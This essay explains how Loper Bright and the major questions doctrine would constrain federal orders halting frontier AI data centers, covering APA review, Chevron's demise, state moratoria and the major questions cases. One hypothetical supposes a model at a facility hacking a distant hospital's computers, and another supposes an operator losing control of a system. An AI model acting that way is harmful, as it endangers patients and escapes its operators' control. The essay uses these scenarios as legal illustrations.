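# Loper Bright and the Major Questions Doctrine as Limits on Federal Power to Halt AI Computing Facilities

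## What legal question does an order to stop an AI facility raise?

Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine are two limits the United States Supreme Court has placed on federal agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. Both limits affect whether a federal agency could issue a halt order to a frontier compute facility. A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop, suspend or throttle computing at a facility, and a frontier compute facility is a data center large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models.

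Whether an agency has the authority to shut down an AI facility would be a minor question if Congress had passed a statute listing when it may do so. The question becomes more serious when the agency has to rely on general language that Congress may have written with very different dangers in mind.

### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency can do only what a statute allows. Lawyers call this grant of power from Congress a delegation. *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a white paper for lawyers who defend agency actions, compares the relationship to that of a principal and an agent. Congress is the principal, and the agency may make certain choices without going back for approval. The range of those choices depends on the terms, context and purpose of the statute. Courts presume that they may review what an agency does. In rare cases, Congress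 leaves a matter so completely to an agency that a judge has no standard to measure the decision against, and courts do not review it.

An agency needs the legal power to stop a facility as well as a good reason. It might be right that a data center is dangerous and still lose in court because Congress never gave it the power to close the facility. An agency that clearly has the power may also lose if it used that power carelessly.

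### Two invented orders

Suppose Congress passed a statute allowing a cabinet secretary to "take such measures as are necessary" against serious hazards from large computing facilities. The statute doesn't list the measures, mention shutdowns or AI models, set a time limit, or require a special procedure.

The Secretary issues two halt orders under this statute. Order A requires one 1-gigawatt facility to stop for 60 days. Order B requires every facility above a computing threshold to stop until further notice. Both orders cover all computing at the affected sites, including training and serving. The Secretary bases Order A on evidence of trouble at that facility and Order B on a judgment that computing at such a scale is dangerous wherever it happens.

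A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Developers had sought to build a data center of that size at East Fishkill, New York, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said it would use as much power as nearly a million homes, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax break'* (2026). According to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings at the AI campus in Abilene, Texas, were complete, which the research organization Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts. At the same rate, all eight would come to a little over 800 megawatts, so the facility in Order A is somewhat larger than Abilene.

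### A rule for an industry and an order to one company

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Congress passed it in 1946 after years of debate, which Bamzai recounts in *On the Interpretive Foundations of the APA* (2024). The APA divides most of what agencies do into rules and orders. A rule is, roughly, an agency statement with future effect that carries out or sets law or policy. An order is the agency's final decision in any other matter, including whether to grant a license. An agency makes a rule when it limits the emissions of all power plants. It issues an order when it finds that one plant broke the limit and tells the owner to close it.

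The difference matters because rules and orders require different procedures. To make a rule, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the serious ones and then issues the final text, a process that can take a year or much longer. It may skip the comments for good cause, such as when waiting would do harm. An order needs no public comment, but the company is usually entitled to notice and some chance to answer the case against it. The form these take depends on the statute and on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

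Two tax cases from Denver show the reasoning. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving a street, setting each owner's share separately, and the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The Court required no individual hearing, because the ordinary remedy for a decision that affects everyone alike is political.

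Order A resembles *Londoner* because it concerns one operator and rests on facts about one site. Order B works more like a rule, because it defines a class and governs everyone in it from now on, and calling it an order does not settle the matter. The line between orders and rules is not perfectly clear, since the APA's definition of a rule also includes some decisions about a single company, such as the rates a utility may charge in future. If only four or five companies own facilities above the threshold, the Secretary could instead send each of them its own copy of Order A. The companies could then fairly complain that the Secretary had made a policy for the industry while avoiding the procedure for making one.

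### What a court asks under section 706

A company that receives a halt order can ask a federal court to set it aside. Section 706 of the APA requires the court to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to interpret the statutes involved (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Scope of review*, 2011). The court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, that violates a constitutional right, that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or that skips a procedure the law requires (OpenJurist, *5 USC 706*). It must also set aside certain findings that lack substantial evidence.

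Whether Congress authorized a shutdown is a question of law. Under the invented statute, a judge would have to decide whether closing a facility is a "measure," and whether a measure is "necessary" when it is merely useful or only when nothing milder would work. If the facility itself is safe but distant users do dangerous things with a model running there, she would also have to decide whether that is a hazard "from" a computing facility. She must answer these questions herself, whatever the Secretary knows about computing.

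Courts treat findings of fact differently. If the Secretary found that the operator of the facility in Order A had lost control of a system running there, the court would ask whether a reasonable person could have drawn that conclusion from the evidence the Secretary had. It would not hold a new trial on the question. The "substantial evidence" standard applies mainly where a statute calls for a formal hearing. Elsewhere courts review findings under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, and the two tests are often much the same.

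That standard also requires what lawyers call reasoned decision-making, which means the Secretary must have considered the relevant factors and must explain how the evidence leads to the choice. A court reviewing Order A might ask why the halt lasts 60 days and not 20, or why the Secretary stopped the serving of old models if the trouble arose in the training of a new one. Order B raises harder questions of the same kind, because the Secretary has to justify the threshold, the missing end date and the inclusion of operators with a clean record. Courts are more deferential in this part of the review than in the rest. *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* explains that a court should not substitute its own judgment for a reasonable choice that the record supports.

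The court works from the materials that were before the agency. The last sentence of section 706, in the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Federal Administrative Procedure Act*, directs the court to review the whole record, or the parts the parties cite, and to consider whether an error caused harm. A Secretary who acts hurriedly on a sparse record cannot count on adding better reasons later.

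In a real case, the parties would argue largely over whether the order raises a question about the agency's judgment or its power. The white paper advises government lawyers to argue, where they can, that the best reading of a statute gives the agency broad discretion and that the agency stayed within it, since the court may then ask only whether the action was reasonable. The Secretary would therefore say that "necessary" leaves the choice of measures to the department, and that a 60-day halt is one such choice. The operator would answer that nobody has yet shown that Congress meant to include shutdowns among those measures. Order B sharpens the disagreement because the Secretary relies on the same few words to claim indefinite control over a whole class of facilities.

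### What the government might stop

"Stopping an AI facility" can mean several quite different things, and a statute that covers one of them may not cover the rest.

The government might cut the building's electricity. This is the bluntest method because it stops all grid-powered activity on the site, including computing unrelated to AI. It would not stop an operator who generates power on the premises. It is also the method most familiar to regulators. Kern notes that a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large users applying for a grid connection to accept being cut off in an emergency. That emergency is a shortage of electricity, however, and the operator's choice of software is irrelevant to it.

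The government might instead stop a training run, the long computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a new model. Developers save their progress regularly, so a pause would mainly delay the work, leave chips idle and perhaps let competitors get ahead. People who use the company's existing models might not notice.

Serving means running a finished model to answer its users, so a halt to serving immediately cuts off those users and any business that has built a product on the model. The halt may still achieve less than it appears to, because a finished model is a set of files, and a developer with spare capacity can run a copy in another building. Order A could stop serving at one facility while the model that worried the Secretary kept running elsewhere. Order B would at least prevent the developer from running it in other buildings above the threshold.

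Finally, the government might let the machines keep running but forbid one group to use them, such as customers in a particular country. This is not strictly a halt order, because no computing has to stop. It can become one in practice if the operator cannot reliably identify members of the group and can comply only by switching the model off for everyone. Such a ban also fits less easily than a power cut under a statute about "computing facilities", because it regulates dealings between people rather than a building. The Secretary would have to explain more fully why the hazard comes from the facility at all.

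### Why the doctrines do not bind the states

States have already paused data center projects without satisfying either doctrine. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide moratorium. It suspends discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions for some uses such as medical care and education, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It covers incomplete applications to build or expand, according to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The pause lasts until a state department finishes a study of environmental effects. Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline, according to Foley. In June, the legislature had passed a stricter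 bill that would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and require data centers to produce their own energy, as WXXI News reported in *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). On November 23, Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed that bill and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

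On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott asked the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to audit data centers and to connect no new ones until the audit was complete. Large users were then requesting 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requests, as TPR reported in *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit is completed* (2026). WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) mentions gaps in the pause for sites that generate their own power and for cities, such as El Paso, outside the ERCOT grid. In September, Abbott added a freeze on environmental permits. The state's environmental agency lifted it in November, soon after he lost re-election, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental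 permits for data centers*. On December 3, ERCOT still expected to finish the audit by December 10, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had pledged her own moratorium, as KEDT reported in *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

Both governors kept new facilities from starting but left running ones alone, so neither pause is a halt order. Developers have challenged state and local moratoria in court, and several jurisdictions have since withdrawn or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the city council of Umatilla, Oregon, declared a state of emergency over the state governor's permit pause because it feared for its tax revenue, and authorized the city manager to seek remedies in court.

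Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine do not help such challengers, because both concern power that Congress has given to the federal executive. Loper Bright interprets section 706 of the APA, which applies only to federal agencies. *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* stresses that the majority rested its holding on that statute, not the Constitution. Under the major questions doctrine, courts ask whether Congress clearly authorized the power an agency claims, and a governor acting under state law does not rely on power from Congress. Hochul's authority over New York permits comes from New York law, and Texas law determines whether Abbott could hold up grid connections by letter. State courts apply their own rules, which may be just as strict. In 2018, for example, Florida's voters amended the state constitution to forbid judges to defer to agencies' readings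 of statutes. The federal Constitution and valid federal statutes still bind the states, but a state legislature starts with a general power to protect health and safety and can share it with state officials as its own constitution permits. The Secretary in the running example has no such general power and must find the authority for Order A and Order B in the words "such measures as are necessary".

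## How do courts read an agency's statute now that Chevron is gone?

The Secretary and the operator in the running example disagree about what Congress meant by "such measures as are necessary". For forty years, courts often settled such disagreements by accepting the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Since June 2024, courts have had to decide for themselves which reading is best.

### Chevron's two steps

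The old rule takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated a whole plant as a single source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions by as much elsewhere on the site. Environmental groups thought each machine was a source. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the matter and accepted the EPA's reading.

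Chevron deference worked in two steps. The court first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If Congress had, the court followed the statute regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court then had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even when the court would have chosen another. The same rule applied if the agency later changed its reading.

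The Secretary would have had a decent case under this rule. A court would have found that Congress had decided nothing about shutdowns, then asked whether a shutdown could reasonably count as a "measure", which it arguably could. But the Secretary would first have had to qualify for deference. The Court had limited Chevron largely to readings that an agency adopted after public comment or a formal hearing, so an order drafted over a weekend might have received no deference. The Court also withheld deference on questions of deep economic and political significance, an exception related to the major questions doctrine.

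### The herring case

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) reached the Supreme Court as a dispute over who should pay for observers on fishing boats. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, a 1976 federal fisheries statute, allows the government to require that boats carry observers who collect data. Congress named three groups that must pay for them: foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific. It capped the fees for the last two at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. It wrote no such provision for Atlantic herring boats.

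The government at one point paid for the observers on herring boats. In 2020, the National Marine Fisheries Service approved a rule that aimed to put observers on half the trips by certain vessels and would make the owners pay for them when the government did not. The Service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could reduce an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

The statute also contained a general clause, much like the one in the running example, that allowed fishery plans to include other measures "determined to be necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing the fishery. Two groups of herring companies sued, and both lost in the courts of appeals. In one case, the majority thought the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the Service. Judge Walker dissented, reasoning that the Service had no power to demand industry-paid observers here because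 Congress had provided for them elsewhere but not in this fishery.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron. It overruled Chevron and sent both cases back without deciding whether the fishermen had to pay.

### The argument over section 706

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, began by saying that the Constitution's framers expected judges to have the final word on what laws mean. But he rested the decision on section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide questions of law. That section also requires courts to review an agency's policy choices and findings of fact deferentially, but it sets no deferential standard for questions of law, and Roberts inferred that Congress had not wanted one. He added that section 706 mentions constitutional and statutory provisions together, and that agencies get no deference on what the Constitution means.

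Chevron's defenders argued that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it means the agency to resolve the ambiguity, so a court that defers is only doing what Congress wanted. Roberts thought this was a fiction, because legislators may have overlooked the question or been unable to express their answer clearly. Courts look for the best reading of an ambiguous statute when no agency is involved, and he saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency is a party. The agency can still contribute its expertise by explaining the technical background to the judge, as agencies did before 1984.

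Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought that many of these questions have no best legal answer. One of her examples was when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein" under a statute the Food and Drug Administration uses to regulate proteins. Another was how many flights over the Grand Canyon are allowed under a statute that calls for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" there. She thought Congress would want scientists and accountable officials to make such choices, and she called the idea that judges have special competence in them "malarkey".

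Kagan also disputed the reading of section 706. She argued that the section sets no standard for reviewing questions of law, and that a court still decides a question of law when it asks whether the agency's reading is reasonable. Roberts conceded in a footnote that the section does not expressly require courts to start afresh, and relied instead on what judges had long done. But that history is mixed. In the 1940s, the Court deferred to a labor board on whether newsboys were "employees", and to another agency on whether a railroad that burned coal was a "producer" of it. Roberts explained these as cases in which the law was bound up with the facts. Kagan answered that an agency that decides whether newsboys are employees is also deciding what "employee" means.

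Near the end of her dissent, Kagan listed questions she expected judges to take over, including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

### What happens to the old rulings

The Supreme Court said it was not calling into question the thousands of earlier decisions that relied on Chevron. If a court held a specific agency action lawful under Chevron, that holding stands, and a challenger needs a special justification to overturn it, beyond the fact that the court deferred to the agency. The EPA's bubble rule, which the Court upheld in Chevron itself, is therefore still good law.

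Kagan doubted that this promise would reassure anyone for long, because a court that wants to overturn an old decision can usually find something to call a special justification. The promise also doesn't protect readings that nobody had challenged. *Chevron's Legacy*, by the law professor Sohoni, compares the surviving decisions to holders of visas of uncertain duration. In April 2026, *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson) still listed the strength of the promise among the open questions. Mulvey and Pepson are not neutral, since Mulvey was lead counsel in the *Loper Bright* case.

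None of this helps a Secretary who halts a facility for the first time. There is no earlier ruling to preserve.

### Skidmore respect

A court may still consider an agency's reading of a statute and be persuaded by it, but is not bound by it. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the weight of an agency's reading depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been. *Loper Bright* kept this rule and treated an agency's reading as especially helpful if it dates from about the time Congress passed the statute and has not changed since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

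A judge would take the department's reading seriously if it had announced, in the year the statute passed, that "measures" included shutdowns, and had repeated this in its guidance ever since. She would give much less weight to a reading that first appeared in Order A, particularly if the department had previously told Congress that it lacked the power. The Secretary might do better by explaining how computing works. If the department shows that harm caused by a model can originate in the building where the model runs, the judge would have a reason to read "hazards from large computing facilities" more broadly.

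Courts have disagreed about how much is left of Skidmore. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), an immigration case, a Ninth Circuit panel began with the agency's reading and asked whether it deserved respect. When the full court declined to rehear the case in 2025, Judge Bumatay objected that the panel had brought Chevron back under another name. In his view, a judge should always begin by asking what the statute's best reading is. Mulvey and Pepson agree, and they expect Skidmore to be reduced to two old rules of interpretation, one favoring early readings and the other favoring consistent ones.

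### Three kinds of delegated discretion

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. The Supreme Court described three ways Congress does this. In each, the judge decides where the agency's discretion ends and then asks only whether the agency reasoned properly within that boundary.

Congress may give an agency the power to define a term. In one of the Court's examples, companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase Congress left the Commission to define by regulation. A court asks which term Congress let the agency define and how far the definition can go before it replaces that term. In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit considered a statute that exempted executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay and let the Secretary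 of Labor define those terms. The court allowed the Secretary to use a minimum salary as part of the definition, but warned that a test that often produced different results from the words Congress chose would replace them.

An agency's power to define a term also applies only within the provision where the term appears. The nuclear provision concerns a duty to notify, so however broadly the Commission defines "substantial safety hazard", it would need authority from another source to close a plant.

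Congress may also let an agency fill in the details of a scheme. The phrase comes from *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), in which Chief Justice Marshall distinguished important subjects, which Congress must regulate itself, from matters of less interest. A court first looks for the scheme. If Congress had required a facility to stop after a certain kind of accident, the Secretary could decide how to deliver the notice and how quickly the machines must power down. Under the invented statute, the decision to stop a facility at all would be hard to call a detail.

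Finally, Congress sometimes limits an agency only with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Court's examples include a provision that directs the EPA to regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". The Court had already interpreted that provision in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the source of *Loper Bright*'s remark about words that leave agencies with flexibility. The EPA lost that case because it had decided to regulate without considering the cost, which it put at $9.6 billion a year, and the Court held that no reasonable reading of "appropriate" allowed this. Even a flexible word therefore has limits, which a court finds by asking what the word modifies, what Congress was trying to achieve, and which considerations nobody could sensibly leave out.

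Sohoni points out that none of the statutes the Court listed uses a set phrase to signal delegation. Congress can leave a choice to an agency without saying so, and courts must then respect that choice. How much power agencies keep will depend largely on how readily judges find such delegations.

### How courts have applied the decision

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shows that a court can review an agency's reading of the law strictly while being lenient about everything else. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. Opponents argued that the board's environmental report had neglected the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled for the board without dissent, though three justices gave different reasons. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion confirmed that courts review an agency's reading of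 a statute "de novo", meaning from scratch, a phrase Roberts had avoided for his own test in *Loper Bright*.

Kavanaugh used the word "detailed" as an example, because the statute requires a detailed report. A court decides what "detailed" means. Whether a particular report is detailed enough depends mostly on facts and on what the agency needs to know, and judges should not second-guess the agency much about that. Mulvey and Pepson accept the distinction but worry that courts will blur it, and they see signs of this in the herring case since it returned to the court of appeals.

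The government also won *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), which concerned kits for assembling guns at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule applying the statute to some kits and unfinished parts. Seven justices rejected a challenge to the rule as a whole. Justice Gorsuch, who had written a long attack on Chevron the year before, relied on ordinary language, observing that people call an unfinished manuscript a novel. He also noted that someone who had never seen one of the kits had made a gun from it in 21 minutes. He used the agency's long practice of regulating some unfinished parts as evidence of what the statute meant, but did not treat it as binding.

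The case is encouraging for a Secretary who wants to apply general words to a new technology, because the statute covered some kits sold online even though Congress was not thinking of them in 1968. But the dispute was over whether these objects were firearms, not whether the bureau could regulate firearms or what it could require of people who sold them. In a dispute over a halt order, the parties would also argue about what the Secretary may do to a facility once it falls under the statute.

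The Federal Communications Commission fared worse. It had repeatedly changed its position on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which determines whether it can stop internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic. Under Chevron, courts had accepted opposite answers from different administrations. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency, decided that broadband is not a telecommunications service, and set aside the latest rules. Under this approach, a new administration cannot gain a power just by reinterpreting an old statute.

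### How much has changed

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that the federal courts of appeals reviewed between 2003 and 2013, when Chevron was still in force. The agencies won 71 percent of the time. Their win rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when the court applied Chevron deference than when it did not.

Agencies will not necessarily lose an extra quarter of their cases now, because courts tended to withhold deference when the agency had acted informally or outside its own field, and its reading may have been weaker in those cases anyway. Agencies can also adapt by claiming less authority. Sohoni, writing in January 2025, thought it too early to measure the effect, and cited a guess by Cass Sunstein, another law professor. Sunstein would be surprised if the increase in agency actions struck down were as small as 3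 or 4 percent, and shocked if it were as large as 30 or 40 percent, though he admitted he was speculating. A comparison of win rates before and after 2024 would have to allow for changes in the cases, since companies may now bring suits they would once have thought hopeless.

Desai argues in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* that the decision matters mainly as a declaration of judicial independence. Courts can consider the same things as before under different headings, and they still know less than agencies about most technical subjects. He also notes that the opinion did not settle how to treat questions that mix law and fact, which are common. He was answering commentators who had called the decision a revolution or the biggest judicial power grab since 1803.

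Desai may well be right about agency work as a whole. Much of it involves applying familiar statutes to new facts, and a judge who reads such a statute for herself will often agree with the agency. His reasons offer less support for an order halting an AI facility, because the Secretary would be claiming a power that no court has recognized, under a statute that does not mention it. Chevron helped agencies most in cases like this, when a reasonable reading of an unclear statute was enough.

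### "Hazards" and "necessary"

Suppose the Secretary issues Order A because a model running at the facility broke into the computers of a hospital 1,000 miles away. The operator argues that a hazard from a computing facility means something like a fire, a chemical leak or an overloaded power line.

The judge decides, as a question of law, whether "hazards" includes what a model does. She would look at how people used the word when Congress passed the statute, what the neighboring sections deal with, and whether Congress covered software elsewhere. If the rest of the statute concerned cooling water and backup generators, the operator's narrower reading would look stronger. The Secretary could reply that a computing facility exists to run software, so the dangers of the software are among the dangers of the facility. *VanDerStok* would help the Secretary answer the objection that Congress had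 never heard of such models.

Whether the model broke into the hospital is a question of fact, on which the Secretary needs only reasonable evidence. Whether the break-in made this facility a "serious" hazard depends partly on what "serious" means and partly on what happened. After *Seven County*, the Secretary could argue that this question resembles asking whether a report is detailed enough. The operator would cite *Loper Bright* and reply that the court must at least decide what "serious" means. The judge would probably give the Secretary a good deal of leeway on this question, if the judge had already accepted that software counts.

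The Secretary will then want to rely on "necessary", because it seems to leave room for judgment. In the power plant provision, Congress had already authorized the EPA to regulate power plants and left it to decide whether doing so was appropriate and necessary. In the invented statute, "necessary" guides the Secretary's choice among the available measures but does not establish whether a shutdown is one of them. A judge could agree that the Secretary has wide discretion over which measures are necessary and still hold that "measures" means inspections, repairs and safety equipment.

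The invented statute also does not specify who decides what is necessary. The power plant provision applies if the EPA's administrator "finds" that regulation is appropriate and necessary, and another of the Court's examples depends on the administrator's "judgment". The Secretary's statute refers to measures that "are necessary", which a judge may take to mean necessary in fact. "Necessary" by itself is also narrower than "appropriate", so the operator can at least ask why the Secretary could not have disconnected the model from the internet, or stopped that one model and left the rest of the building running.

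Even if the judge accepts that shutdowns are available and that the Secretary may decide when they are needed, *Michigan v. EPA* suggests that the Secretary must consider a halt's disadvantages. For Order A, the Secretary would have to weigh 60 days of idle machines and interrupted service against a danger the department has found. Order B is harder to defend because it also stops operators with clean records, and the Court expects a clearer grant from Congress when an agency claims a more important power.

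## What makes a question major, and what must the agency then show?

Courts usually decide what an agency may do by finding the best reading of the statute. When an agency claims one of the largest powers, the major questions doctrine also requires it to show clear congressional authorization, which is a harder test.

The idea behind the major questions doctrine predates its name. In a 1986 article, Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, suggested that Congress is more likely to have settled major questions itself and left minor ones to agencies. The Court cited the article in 2000. It first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

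### Six cases

The government lost all six cases below. Several of the figures come from *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the President's tariffs and the justices argued at length about the earlier cases.

| Case | Statutory words | Power claimed | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "drugs" and "devices" | Regulate, and even ban, tobacco products | A national industry | Agency lost, 5–4 |
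| *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) | "air pollutant" | Require permits because of greenhouse gas emissions | Millions of small sources, such as hotels and offices | Agency lost on this point, 5–4 |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Ban evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion | Agency lost, 6–3 |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Make large employers require vaccination or weekly tests | 84 million workers | Court blocked the rule, 6–3 |
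| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Shift the country's electricity away from coal | Coal's share to fall from 38 to 27 percent; billions in compliance costs | Agency lost, 6–3 |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" rules on student aid | Cancel student debt | $430 billion | Government lost, 6–3 |

In most of these cases, the statute's words could cover what the agency wanted to do, but the Court concluded that Congress had not granted the power. The statute in the tobacco case defined drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", which fairly describes nicotine. Greenhouse gases pollute the air, and keeping tenants in their homes can slow the spread of an infection.

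The Court often relied on other parts of the law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told Congress for decades that it could not regulate cigarettes as customarily sold, and Congress had passed several statutes on their labeling and advertising without banning them. The Court reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs, the FDA would have to remove them from the market as unsafe, which Congress had evidently not wanted. In the eviction case, the sentence after the one the government relied on lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, which the Court thought showed the kind of regulation Congress had in mind.

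### The signs of a major question

The Court has never given a complete list of what makes a question major, but it returns to the same few features.

One factor is the size of what the agency wants to do. The plan in the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would have canceled up to $10,000 of student debt for borrowers with incomes under $125,000, and up to $20,000 for those who had received federal grants for students in financial need. It would have affected nearly every borrower. In the power plant case, the government itself projected higher electricity prices, the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. Political significance is harder to measure, but the Court looks for a matter that the public and Congress are already arguing about.

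Courts also become suspicious when an agency discovers a large power in an old statute. The EPA based its plan for coal on section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, which fills a gap between two larger programs. The agency had used that section only a handful of times since 1970.

The agency's past practice matters too. Before 2015, the EPA had always set limits under section 111 by asking how cleanly a plant could run with better equipment or methods. The 2015 limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them that way, so an owner had to produce less electricity, invest in gas, wind or solar power, or buy emission credits. In the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), Chief Justice Roberts quoted Justice Frankfurter's 1941 remark that if the officials most likely to use a power have never claimed it, that is evidence they do not have it.

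This inference is weaker when the danger is new, because officials may have had no reason to use the power before. The government made a similar argument in *Nebraska*, where it defended an unprecedented plan as a response to an unprecedented pandemic. The Court answered that the question was who had the authority to act, not whether something should be done.

Another sign of a major question is a poor match between the power and the agency's expertise. The EPA had told Congress in a budget request that forecasting trends in electricity transmission and storage required skills it had not traditionally needed. Roberts concluded that Congress would not have asked the agency to decide how much coal the country should burn. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects people from dangers at work, and the Court doubted that those dangers included a virus that people could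 also catch at home, at school or at a sporting event.

The Court also hesitates when a federal agency enters a field that the states usually govern. It gave this as a reason in the eviction case, because state law generally governs landlords and tenants. Justice Gorsuch listed it as a separate sign of a major question in his *West Virginia* concurrence, though the majority did not rely on it.

Finally, the Court asks whether Congress has considered the same policy and declined to adopt it. Congress had repeatedly rejected programs like the EPA's, had let its own eviction ban lapse, and had not passed bills for mass loan forgiveness. This evidence is often ambiguous. A bill may fail because most legislators oppose the policy, because they ran out of time, or because they thought the agency already had the power.

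An agency can lose under the major questions doctrine even when some signs of a major question are absent, and Justice Gorsuch says that the signs are not a checklist. The Secretary of Education lost on student loans although he runs the federal loan program, and the FDA lost although it knows as much about drugs as any part of the government.

### What counts as clear authorization

If a court decides that a question is major, the agency needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" (*West Virginia*, reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). The rest of the opinion shows what the Court means by this.

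The EPA argued that shifting production from coal to cleaner sources is a "system" that reduces emissions. Roberts agreed that the word could cover this. But a dictionary can't show which of a word's possible meanings Congress had in mind. The broader the word, the less a reader learns from the fact that a policy fits its definition, and almost any set of connected things is a system.

The government pointed out that Congress had used "system" elsewhere in the Clean Air Act to describe emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell the right to pollute. Roberts thought this hurt the government's case. Congress had written those provisions in 1990, when emissions trading was new and much discussed, and had amended section 111 at the same time without mentioning trading there. In the acid rain program, Congress had also set the limit on emissions itself and let companies trade to meet it.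 Under the EPA's reading of section 111, the agency would have chosen the limit, and the word "system" would not have restricted its choice.

In *Nebraska*, the Court began with the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. To "modify" a rule is to change it moderately, and earlier secretaries had used the power to "waive" only to lift particular requirements. The Secretary had waived whole provisions on loan forgiveness and replaced them with new ones. The Court held that neither word allowed this, alone or in combination. It turned to the major questions doctrine only after reaching that conclusion, so the government would probably have lost without the doctrine.

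Congress does not have to use a particular phrase. Gorsuch explains in *Learning Resources* that "tariff," "duty," "tax on imported goods," or any equally clear phrase would have authorized the President's tariffs. He also describes four things that help a court decide whether authorization is clear: whether the agency relies on vague or obscure language, whether it is applying an old statute to a new kind of problem, how the government has read the statute in the past, and whether the power suits the agency's expertise. Several of these are also signs that a question is major. An agency that has never used a power, for example, is more likely both to face the stricter test and to fail it.

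General statutory language can still be enough. On the day it blocked the OSHA rule, the Court voted 5–4 in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) to let another vaccine requirement take effect, for workers at hospitals and other facilities that accept money from Medicare and Medicaid, the government's main health insurance programs. The statute did not mention vaccines, but it let the Secretary of Health and Human Services impose conditions he found necessary for patients' health and safety. Requiring vaccination was a new use of that power, but the majority stressed that the department had long required such facilities to control infections.

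### Gorsuch's justification

Gorsuch thinks the doctrine protects the separation of powers, because the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. He uses the familiar comparison of Congress to a principal and the executive branch to its agent. A principal can't foresee everything, so some of its instructions will be broad, and an ambitious agent may exploit them to do things the principal never intended. He concludes that courts should not find an extraordinary power in doubtful language.

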